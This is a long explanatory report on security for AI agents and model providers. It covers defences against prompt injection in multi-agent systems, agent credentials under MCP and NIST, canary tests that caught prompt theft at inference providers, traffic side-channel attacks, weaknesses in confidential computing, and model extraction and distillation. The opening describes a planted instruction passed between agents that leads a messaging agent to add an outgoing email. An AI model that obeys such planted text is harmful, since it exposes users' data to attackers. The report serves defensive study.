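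The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator put the summary into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent, which treated the whole sentence as a request from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

Multi-CaMeL gives its agents separate channels for instructions and data, much like a parameterised query. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool's output.

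Across five models, with 949 attacks on each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with each agent protected separately. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, which lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on the industrial tasks. The attacks were fixed and fairly weak, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so the results are weak evidence of how much protection the strongest models would gain. The better evidence for multi-CaMeL is that it closes the route used by every attack that still succeeded when agents were protected separately.

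### Whose permissions does an agent use?

CaMeL's checks run inside the assistant's own software, and a mistake there can expose everything the assistant's credentials give access to. The database and other services therefore need to limit what the assistant can do too, which requires them to identify which agent is calling and on whose behalf.

Many people give an agent their own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that a service then can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system it works for. An employee can then delegate part of her access to the agent through OAuth, with a token that covers one task and expires soon after.

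Ordinary OAuth scopes are often too broad for this, since "read orders" usually means all orders. Fisher and Galluzzo mention an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions. For each email, the support company's software could request a token that allows access only to the sender's orders and expires after five minutes. The database would then reject a query for anyone else's orders, even if the model had followed the fraudster's instructions. The software has to choose the account, because the fraudster could trick the model into choosing the wrong one.

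### Why an agent should not pass a token on

Suppose an employee's token gives access to her company's order system, mail and payroll. To find a parcel, her assistant uses a courier's tracking service and sends the token to prove who she is. The courier can now read her mail and use the order system and payroll too. If the courier passes the token to a mapping company, that company gets the same access, as does anyone who steals the token from either company.

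The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the shared protocol through which agents use outside tools, has rules against this. According to the login-software vendor WorkOS, the agent's software gets its tokens from a separate authorisation server, which deals with the user. The specification's July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires the agent's software to name the tool server each token is for when requesting it. Each tool server must check that any token it receives was meant for it. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, a tool server also must not forward that token to another service and must get a separate one for each service it calls.

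Under these rules, the courier gets a token that works only for parcel tracking. Payroll would reject that token, provided payroll makes the same check. The lack of such a check helped the intruder at Railway.

MCP makes authorisation optional, so a tool server can comply with the protocol and still accept requests from anyone. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), applied its rules only to HTTP connections and told developers not to use them for tools that communicate with the agent over standard input and output. A token can be tied to one server only if the authorisation server supports this. WorkOS writes that developers "still widely omitted" two steps, naming the server when requesting a token and checking on the server that the token was issued for it, although the naming rule dates from June 2025.

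Even a correctly restricted token doesn't show why an agent is making a request. If the support assistant has a token for the whole order database, the fraudster's query passes every check in MCP, because the assistant is using the token with the service it was meant for.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet produced a guide to agent identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The conference organiser Identiverse says the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

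By mid-November, the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and was still collecting more. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed even a draft project description as a future step. (The page now calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".) NIST has separately issued draft advice on managing tokens. Companies deploying agents today therefore have to rely on general standards such as OAuth, and on newer extensions that not every service supports.

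### The limits of human approval

Most of these designs rely on a person for decisions that software can't make. CaMeL can prompt the user about an unfamiliar recipient, and the Rule of Two requires supervision for an agent with all three properties. The person then has to notice the one bad request among many good ones.

Willison worries that users who face constant requests for approval will start to approve everything, and says even a cautious expert can slip when tired. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to attacks in which a thief who has someone's password sends repeated login prompts until the owner accepts one. The comparison is plausible, but those prompts come from an attacker, while most of an agent's requests are legitimate. It also doesn't show how often people approve a harmful action by an agent.

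The workload is easier to estimate. If the support company answers 2,000 emails a day and staff spend 30 seconds approving each draft, they spend nearly 17 hours a day on approvals. If software sends the replies that pass its policy and refers the other 2% to staff, they can check those 40 drafts in 20 minutes at the same speed. They would have time to spend much longer on each one.

Tallam and Miller propose matching the level of approval to the risk. The agent could read ordinary data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before some changes to the user's own files, and need stronger approval to send email or transfer money. This would help an office assistant that mostly reads, but it would do little for the support desk, where every reply is an outgoing email.

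The reviewer also has to see the right information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a vigilant user could miss data hidden in invisible characters, and that checking a draft through a voice assistant is harder than reading it on a screen. The support company's software could remove such characters and show whose data each draft contains next to the recipient's name. Staff could then see, without working it out from the text, that the fraudster was about to receive another customer's order.

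Approving a plan once, before the agent starts, would reduce the number of approval prompts. Fisher and Galluzzo report that AI companies are working on this. The approach fits CaMeL well, because untrusted text can't add steps to the program after the user has approved it. But when approving the plan, the user may not yet know which address the program will find in the meeting notes.

MCP lets a tool server ask the user for details during a task, so a malicious server could ask for a password. The specification includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way, but an attacker can ignore it.

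### Modes that cut outside connections

A provider can also remove the ways data could leave the system, so the user has nothing to approve. OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* explains that the mode switches off certain tools that an attacker could use to extract data. The model doesn't decide whether these tools are on, so a malicious prompt can't make it switch them back on.

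Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages and disables Agent Mode and Deep Research, according to Gend's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode*. When ChatGPT reads a copy that OpenAI already holds, the attacker's server receives no request, so the web address can't carry data to it. OpenAI applies this block inside its own systems, which an employer's firewall can't reach.

Lockdown Mode is optional. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents it as protection for higher-risk users and introduces warning labels on some features for everyone else. Someone who asks ChatGPT about confidential files may lose little by turning it on, but someone who needs current news or wants ChatGPT to book a trip loses those functions. Because Lockdown Mode limits where data can go but not what the model reads, a stored page can still contain a planted instruction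 that makes ChatGPT give a false answer.

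## Does encryption keep prompts and answers private?

Lockdown Mode limits where ChatGPT can send a user's data, but OpenAI still receives everything the user types. The support company's inference provider likewise receives every customer email in full. TLS doesn't prevent this, because the provider has to decrypt a prompt before its model can process it.

### Where the encryption ends

Suppose the support company sends its requests through a router, a commercial intermediary that forwards each one to one of many inference providers. A customer's email then crosses three encrypted connections: from the assistant to the company's gateway, from the gateway to the router, and from the router to the provider. The gateway and the router each decrypt the email and encrypt it again. If the provider passes the request to another company, that company can read it too.

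The gateway can use TLS to verify that it has reached the genuine router, but not to verify the later connections, because it takes no part in them. For those, the company relies on promises from the router's operator and the providers.

The strictest common promise is zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after serving the request. This goes further than a promise not to train on customers' data. The anoni.net community (2026), in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, notes that OpenRouter customers who switch off training in their account settings avoid providers that train on prompts, but their prompts may still go to providers that store them. According to 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, OpenRouter's documentation makes an exception to ZDR for essential safety processes. Customers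 can't easily check any of these promises, because a provider that secretly keeps a prompt returns the same answer as one that deletes it.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Between July and November 2026, the US cybersecurity company Dragos tested such promises from outside. Its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing secrets that existed nowhere else. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported that the tests found breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored ZDR settings.

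Each prompt contained a unique web link and canary tokens, or fake secrets. Some of the tokens were working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts that logged all activity, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so when someone used it, the researchers could identify the request it came from and the model, router and privacy setting used.

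The researchers also had to work out where on the route the leak had occurred, so they mapped the routes in two ways. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. The researchers also sent slightly malformed requests. When a provider rejects one, each router on the way back wraps the error in its own message, and the nested messages show which companies handled the request. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system they couldn't identify.

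An attempt to use one of the keys proves that someone obtained text from that prompt, unless the key leaked from Dragos's own records. A leak at Dragos would probably have exposed keys sent to many services, but the stolen keys came from particular providers at particular times. An opened link is weaker evidence of theft, because security software often opens links to check them for malware. Neither event shows by itself which company on the route was responsible. The experiment also can't detect a thief who copies prompts but never uses the secrets in them, so it may have missed other leaks.

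### Thieves inside three providers

Dragos's most serious finding was that attackers were stealing prompts from three inference providers, none of which knew until the researchers told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request the researchers had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too. The researchers couldn't observe this directly, but an attacker would have had little reason to take only their prompts.

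Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. If so, ZDR couldn't have protected the keys, because it covers only what a provider keeps after it has served a request. But KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. The attacker could also have got the keys from a log of all incoming requests, including rejected ones, and in that case deleting the log would have helped.

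In the two smaller breaches, the stolen requests included some marked zero data retention (ZDR). The attacker may have copied them as they passed through the system, or the provider may have stored them despite promising not to. Either way, the customer's setting didn't keep those prompts secret.

Someone also took keys that had been sent to two different providers and used them together, almost immediately, from a single rented server. Dragos takes this as a sign that one attacker had broken into both providers. A buyer of stolen prompts from two separate thieves could have done the same, though the speed makes that less likely.

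The attacker searched the empty accounts for files and more secrets, tried to switch on AI models and tried to add new users, much as thieves do in LLMjacking cases. Tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services used the stolen keys. From 1 November, the attacker also used ARTEX, the AI framework that Amazon's decoys had recorded, but only to confirm that the keys still worked.

### Resellers who read their logs

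Other leaks required no break-in. On an inference marketplace, independent sellers offer to run models, and each request goes to the seller that charges least. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using the marketplace's standard logging features.

Some sellers kept the logs and also used them. People on what looked like home internet connections opened the planted links and tried the passwords by hand. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to a test server with full administrator rights. The way these attempts were typed is good evidence that a person had read the prompts.

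A customer can end up on such a marketplace without choosing it. Dragos found a router that was forwarding some of its traffic there without disclosing this, though the operator says the forwarding has stopped. Some of the cheap capacity on these marketplaces comes from stolen keys, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Dragos*.

### The links sent to MiniMax

Dragos also described a Chinese AI developer whose systems opened planted links. Moore later told Reuters that the developer was MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. Between July and October, something opened the links in more than half of the prompts the researchers sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so those settings evidently gave no protection here.

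The evidence that the leak happened at MiniMax is strong because the researchers could compare routes. The same visitor, using an internet connection in Singapore, opened links sent through different providers, but only when the request reached MiniMax's own cloud. It did not open them when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their machines. According to 송's description of OpenRouter's email to customers, when the researcher sent the same tests to other models at the same providers, nobody opened the links, with one exception.

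MiniMax said on 24 November that its security system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged the links and automatically opened some of them to look for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had since deleted the links, and had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached outsiders.

This explanation fits much of the evidence, including the delay and the fact that nobody used the planted Amazon keys. The visits came 40 to 130 hours after the requests, so MiniMax must have stored at least the links. A filter that checked links on arrival would have opened them at once. Before publishing its notice, MiniMax had told StreamLake, one of the companies that forwarded requests, that it had used content moderation until 22 October and switched on ZDR afterwards. Customers heard this third-hand, through StreamLake and OpenRouter. If it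 is right, customers who had selected ZDR before that date were using an endpoint that didn't provide it.

The explanation doesn't account for one secret link, which turned up in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the researchers had sent it. Three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted the full link had access to a stored copy. KBY Technologies concludes that this was a copy of the full prompt, but a log of links would have been enough. The person may have been investigating Dragos's complaint. The incident shows that people as well as an automatic scanner had access to the links.

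Moore also detected attempts to download private code repositories that MiniMax requests had mentioned. These attempts came after the scraping of links seemed to stop on 22 October. Nobody has established who made them or whether any succeeded. MiniMax did not address the attempts or the Feishu chat in its public statement.

Choosing a data centre in another country didn't prevent the exposure. Atlas Cloud, a US company that resells access to MiniMax's models, had chosen MiniMax's Singapore data centres so that nobody would process its customers' data in China. Chinese rules forbid AI providers from unlawfully keeping records that can identify a user, but the anoni.net community notes that these rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China.

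### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. It said it had notified all customers who might be affected and that the tests showed no breach of its own systems. By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers, and neither it nor Dragos had said whether they were the three that attackers had broken into.

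An endpoint must now pass validation before it regains ZDR status. OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. Such tests are better than taking a provider's word, but they work best on careless providers, because a dishonest one could store every prompt and never open a link or try a key.

Cornelißen summarises accounts of incidents published by three providers. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* cautions that Dragos's report doesn't link these accounts to the removals. The accounts do show how much the value of zero data retention (ZDR) depends on how a prompt leaks.

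| Provider | What happened | Could ZDR have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token by mistake, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts | Yes, because a provider that keeps no prompts has no samples to lose |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server and could read requests while it processed them | No, because the attacker didn't need stored copies |
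| Novita | A routing error sent some MiniMax requests to MiniMax that Novita had not meant to send there | Only if MiniMax had kept the promise too |

The Together AI samples came mainly from four days in June and July, and the thief searched them for credentials. The company has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts. Phala's incident affected requests sent through OpenRouter to one DeepSeek model between 21 October and 8 November.

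### What encrypted traffic reveals

Even if every company on the route keeps its promises, someone who sees only the encrypted traffic can still learn something about a conversation. TLS hides the words but not how much data is sent or when it arrives, and chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it.

Suppose a service sends each token in a separate message and adds a fixed 120 bytes of packaging. If the answer begins " I", " can", "not", " help", someone observing the encrypted traffic sees messages of 122, 124, 123 and 125 bytes. Subtracting 120 gives the length of each token. Many different sentences could produce those four lengths, but a longer sequence gives the observer more information, and answers on the same topic tend to share words and structure.

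Microsoft researchers disclosed an attack based on such patterns, Whisper Leak, in November 2025. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) reports that a government with access to an internet provider could use it, as could anyone on the same local network or Wi-Fi router as the user. The observer chooses a topic in advance and tries to tell which conversations are about it, but the attack doesn't recover the user's words.

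The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that came back from 28 models. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98%. This score, which The Hacker News calls a success rate, measures how well a classifier ranks the target conversations above the others across all possible alarm thresholds, not the share of alarms that are correct.

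That share matters more to someone who monitors a whole network, where very few people ask about the chosen topic. The researchers estimated what would happen with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For many models, they could raise the threshold enough to eliminate false alarms and still catch 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations. Even finding one in ten might be enough for a government looking for dissidents. These percentages are projected from a smaller test, and they assume that the observer has collected examples from the same model and that real users' questions resemble the single questions the researchers used.

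Timing can leak information even without packet sizes. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. Correct guesses arrive in quick bursts, so the timing of an answer shows which parts were easy to predict. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr used these timing differences to identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with more than 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between particular messages or infer the user's language. An attacker who could also send messages could recover phone and credit card numbers, but only on open-source systems.

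*When Speculation Spills Secrets* tested whether an observer could pick out the user's prompt from a known set of 50, which is an easier task. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. When the model's word choice varied little, the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time with each of four speculative methods. With more variation, success ranged from 24% to over 99%, depending on the method. These figures apply to an observer who already has a short list of likely prompts, as might happen with a medical chatbot that offers standard questions.

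### Padding and batching

A provider can pad each message with random or fixed amounts of extra data so that its size reveals less about the token inside, but padding doesn't hide when the message arrives. After Microsoft's disclosure, OpenAI and Microsoft added random text of varying length to streamed answers, and Mistral made a similar change. The extra data uses bandwidth, and OpenAI lets developers switch the padding off if they trust the network.

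Batching sends several tokens together, which leaves an observer fewer sizes and times to measure. If a model produces 50 tokens a second and the service sends them in groups of five, text appears ten times a second, and few readers would notice. Sending a 300-token answer all at once would hide the most, but the user would wait six seconds to see any text. An observer could still see the answer's approximate length and how long it took.

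The Whisper Leak paper tested random padding, batching and fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. To hide everything, a service would have to send messages of the same size at the same intervals for the same length of time, whatever the answer. This would waste bandwidth on short answers and delay long ones.

The company can easily avoid much of the problem with its support assistant by turning off streaming and receiving each draft in one piece, since no one watches the drafts being written. An employee who uses a chatbot in a hotel can connect through a VPN, which adds another layer of encryption. This would make it harder for the hotel to separate the chatbot's packets from her other traffic, but the hotel could still see packet sizes and timing, and the VPN company could see which service she was using.

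### Computing that the operator cannot read

Padding doesn't stop the provider from reading prompts and answers. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by processing data in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It relies on attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software running in the protected environment.

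1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that it doesn't reveal to the provider.
2. As the software loads, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, called a measurement. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The protected software creates a pair of keys. It publishes one for encryption and keeps the matching private key in protected memory.
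4. The customer's program sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the fingerprint and the public key, and the chip's maker vouches for the signature.
5. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old report.
6. If everything matches, the program encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the protected software can decrypt it, and it encrypts the answer before sending it back.

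Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover them too. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips offer a confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU works with a protected virtual machine, the two encrypt the data passing between them, and the GPU signs its own report, which the customer can check.

Apple pursues the same goal differently in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for a user's iPhone or Mac. The servers use Apple's own chips, and their software leaves out the usual tools for remote login, so administrators have no ordinary way to look at a request. The servers are designed to delete a user's data after answering. Apple publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect and records each version's fingerprint in a public log. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers that can prove they run a logged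 version, and a relay run by another company hides the device's network address from Apple.

In such a system, a router or server at the provider's entrance handles only encrypted text. Dragos suspects that an attacker copied requests at a provider's entrance in October. With this system in place, the attacker could not have read them. This holds only if the customer encrypts the prompt so that only the protected software can decrypt it. If an ordinary web server decrypts the prompt first, an attacker can copy the readable text there.

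The same encryption also prevents an AI firewall in the gateway from reading the emails. The support company would need to filter each email on its own servers before encrypting it, or run the filter inside the protected environment.

The customer still has to trust the maker of the chip, whose keys authenticate the report, and the software that the report identifies. The fingerprint proves which version is running but not that it is safe. A program written to forward every prompt to another company would also have a valid fingerprint, so someone has to inspect the code before adding it to the approved list. The customer's program also must not connect when a check fails. An outside observer can still measure the size and timing of the answers.

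The incident at Phala shows why this check matters even when a company sells inference on protected hardware. According to Cornelißen, Phala's compromised server was in live use without the full set of protections. Attestation could have exposed this gap if the report covered the missing protection and someone read it. For the affected requests, OpenRouter would have had to do the checking, because its customers had no direct connection to Phala's server.

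### A device between the processor and its memory

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on this hardware. They built a device from ordinary parts for less than $1,000 and placed it between a server's processor and its memory modules to record all the data passing through. The attack also requires administrator control of the server's main operating system, which the machine's operator already has.

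The processor had encrypted this data, but Intel's and AMD's server chips always encrypted a given value at a given memory address the same way. An observer could therefore tell when a value repeated, and could work out a secret key by watching a program use it. The researchers extracted keys from fully updated machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports.

With a stolen signing key, an operator can forge a report. The customer's program then accepts the signature and fingerprint and sends its prompt to an unprotected machine. The researchers showed that this also defeats Nvidia's confidential mode, because a customer who relies on a forged report for the virtual machine can't tell that the GPU is working with an unprotected one. Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the operator, who has the easiest physical access to the server.

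When the researchers published the attack, AMD said it planned no fix, and Intel said its position on such attacks had not changed. Both companies consider physical attacks outside what these products are designed to stop. The researchers suggested software changes that would make repeated values harder to spot, but expected them to add high overhead. Memory encryption that never produces the same result twice would address the cause, but it needs extra storage and time for every piece of data, and an ordinary update can't add it to existing processors.

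A large cloud company can reduce the risk with locked rooms, cameras and server inspections. These protect customers from a thief or a dishonest technician, but not from the company itself. On a marketplace where sellers run servers at home, the report is much weaker evidence, because a seller can install the device without anyone noticing. Confidential computing still makes mass copying harder, because a TEE.fail attacker has to open a server, whereas the attacker in October needed only network access to a provider's systems.

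### What a customer can do

If the support company doesn't need a router, it can start by sending its prompts directly to the company that runs the model. Dragos considers this the smallest exposure short of the support company running its own model, although the prompts can still leak through a breach or a data-sharing agreement. Large US providers also opened planted links in the tests, and one did so more than two months after a single request to its search service.

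If the company does use OpenRouter, it can list the providers it accepts instead of using the default selection. It can also set `provider.zdr` to true, which restricts requests to endpoints with ZDR status, and change `provider.data_collection` from `allow` to `deny`, which excludes providers that may store data. The company should then check that these settings change where its requests go, because Moore warns that a privacy flag "only binds the first hop".

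The next step is to send the provider less data. Software can remove passwords and API keys from prompts before they leave the company, and this works well for keys with a recognisable format. It misses sensitive data that doesn't look like a key, according to Network Security Magazine. The support company could also replace each customer's name and address with a placeholder such as CUSTOMER_1 and restore the real details in the reply. The provider would still see the complaint, in which the customer may identify herself.

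Some governments restrict what their staff may enter. Hong Kong's July 2026 guide tells staff not to put classified or personal data into external AI services, and Taiwan's guidelines bar confidential and personal information. A support desk that uses an outside provider couldn't follow such a rule, because nearly every email the desk receives contains personal data.

Customers can plant canary tokens of their own by putting a different fake key in the test prompts they send to each provider. An attempt to log in with one of these keys then also reveals which route leaked. The test prompts need to be frequent, because Dragos's largest theft took place in a few short periods. If a thief copied requests for one hour in a day, a single canary sent at a random time would have about a 4% chance of being copied, while sending one every half-hour would guarantee that at least one was. The canary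 would still raise an alarm only if the thief tried the key. The test prompts should go to a model without tools, or the model might use the key itself and raise a false alarm.

When a canary or a provider's notice reveals a leak, the company has to assume that outsiders have everything it sent during the affected period. Atlas Cloud told customers who had used MiniMax's M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash models to assume this and to revoke any exposed keys. A company can replace a key within minutes, but it can't make a customer's leaked complaint or home address private again.

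A company can keep its prompts off other companies' servers only by running the model itself. The free programs Ollama and llama.cpp run open models on an ordinary computer, though Ollama also has a cloud mode that sends the work to remote servers. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this purpose is Nvidia's DGX Spark, at $6,950. The company then has to secure the machine, because attackers find exposed AI servers quickly. A model small enough to fit on the machine may also write worse replies than a hosted one.

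Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work. The support company could use a local model for emails about medical products or payment disputes and send general questions about opening hours to a provider. It would also have to sort the emails on its own machine, because a provider that did the sorting would see them all.

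## Can a model be copied by customers who only query it?

The support company's provider also has secrets to protect. Every answer it sells contains some information about its model, and a customer can send millions of questions without breaking into the provider's systems.

A customer could use a model's answers to calculate some of its weights, or to train another model to behave similarly. Researchers have calculated weights of commercial models this way, but only for a small part of each model. Training another model on the answers, called distillation, happens on a much larger scale, and US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of it. Neither method yields the full weights, which a thief would have to take from the provider's machines.

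### Calculating weights from scores

Before a model picks a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its last layer turns this list into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores: in the smallest version of the open model LLaMA, it has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that an outsider can exploit this difference in length.

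Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and computes a hidden vector of two numbers for each prompt. Each word has two weights in the last layer. A word's score is its first weight times the first hidden number, plus its second weight times the second hidden number. If "parcel" has weights 2 and 1, and prompt A produces the hidden numbers 1 and 2, the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

| Word | Weights | Score for prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Score for prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Score for prompt C, hidden vector (5, 0) |
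|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| no | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| late | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| parcel | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| refund | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

The customer sees only the scores, but in every row the score for C is twice the score for B minus the score for A. Any other prompt would also produce a column that combines A and B, because only the model's two hidden numbers change from prompt to prompt. The table's rank is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built. Here the rank is 2, the same as the hidden size.

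This works for a model of any size. Let W be the last layer, with one row per token and h columns, and let H contain the hidden vectors for n prompts. The table of scores is Q = W × H. Its rank can't exceed h, and normally reaches h once the customer has sent at least h varied prompts. Because computers round their numbers, the columns of a real table never fit this pattern exactly, so the researchers looked for the point after which further prompts added only rounding error. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, this gave an estimate within about one of the true hidden size, 2,048.

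The columns for A and B also reveal the last layer in a disguised form. The pair for "yes" is (1, 3) and the pair for "no" is (2, 1). These are the true weights after the same mixing of first and second numbers. The customer can't undo the mixing, but the disguised layer produces the same scores if the hidden numbers are mixed in the opposite way.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They extracted the last layer of two small ones, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the hidden size, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were right.

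The last layer is a small part of a large model. It has about 131 million weights in the smallest LLaMA, or 2% of the total, and 0.4% of the weights in the 65-billion-weight version. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, where the calculations are not linear and this algebra no longer works.

OpenAI's interface gave customers probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let them raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used this to push four tokens at a time into the top five and compare them with a fixed reference token. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One of the paper's suggestions was to stop customers from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

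Such changes also affect honest customers. A company that wants a model to sort emails into "refund", "delivery" and "other" can raise the scores of those words so that the model answers with one of them. If the provider removes that control, the company needs another way to limit the answers to those three words.

### Training on the answers

Distillation can work from a model's answers alone, without its scores. A developer sends prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer then trains its own model, the student, until it tends to give the teacher's answers to those prompts. The student has its own weights and can differ from the teacher in size and design. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

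Answers that show the teacher's working are especially useful. A student trained only on "17 × 24 = 408" learns one result, but if it is also trained on the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, it can learn a method. Many current models write out these steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. According to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), training on these traces works much better than training on final answers alone.

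A teacher model can also grade the student model's work. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's better attempts at a task, and a developer can use the teacher to identify those attempts. A request to mark an essay or a piece of code against a list of criteria looks like one a school or software company might send.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says the companies used resellers that run large networks of such accounts, because it doesn't sell Claude in China.

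Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) added four more Chinese companies. The counts below are Anthropic's own and cover periods of different lengths.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
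| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count given |

Anthropic said in February that it had traced the campaigns through network addresses, information attached to requests, and similarities in the systems that sent them. Accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. Information in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic switched to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said other companies, which it did not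 name, had confirmed some of the attributions.

Anthropic is well placed to count the requests that reached its servers and see that accounts shared payment cards. It had to infer who was behind the accounts, and its announcement includes no account records that outsiders could check. Anthropic has even less direct evidence of how much the answers improved the other companies' models. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't quantify them precisely. Anthropic also competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it benefits if people believe the accusations.

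The September report describes stronger evidence in one case, though this again rests on Anthropic's word. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. If so, Anthropic could see what the answers were for instead of guessing from traffic patterns.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published its story, and TechInformed found no public response from them. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June letter in which Anthropic first accused Alibaba, before the larger count in September. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Silence is weak evidence either way, since a company may refuse to comment on a false accusation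 as readily as on a true one.

### OpenAI, Google and the US government

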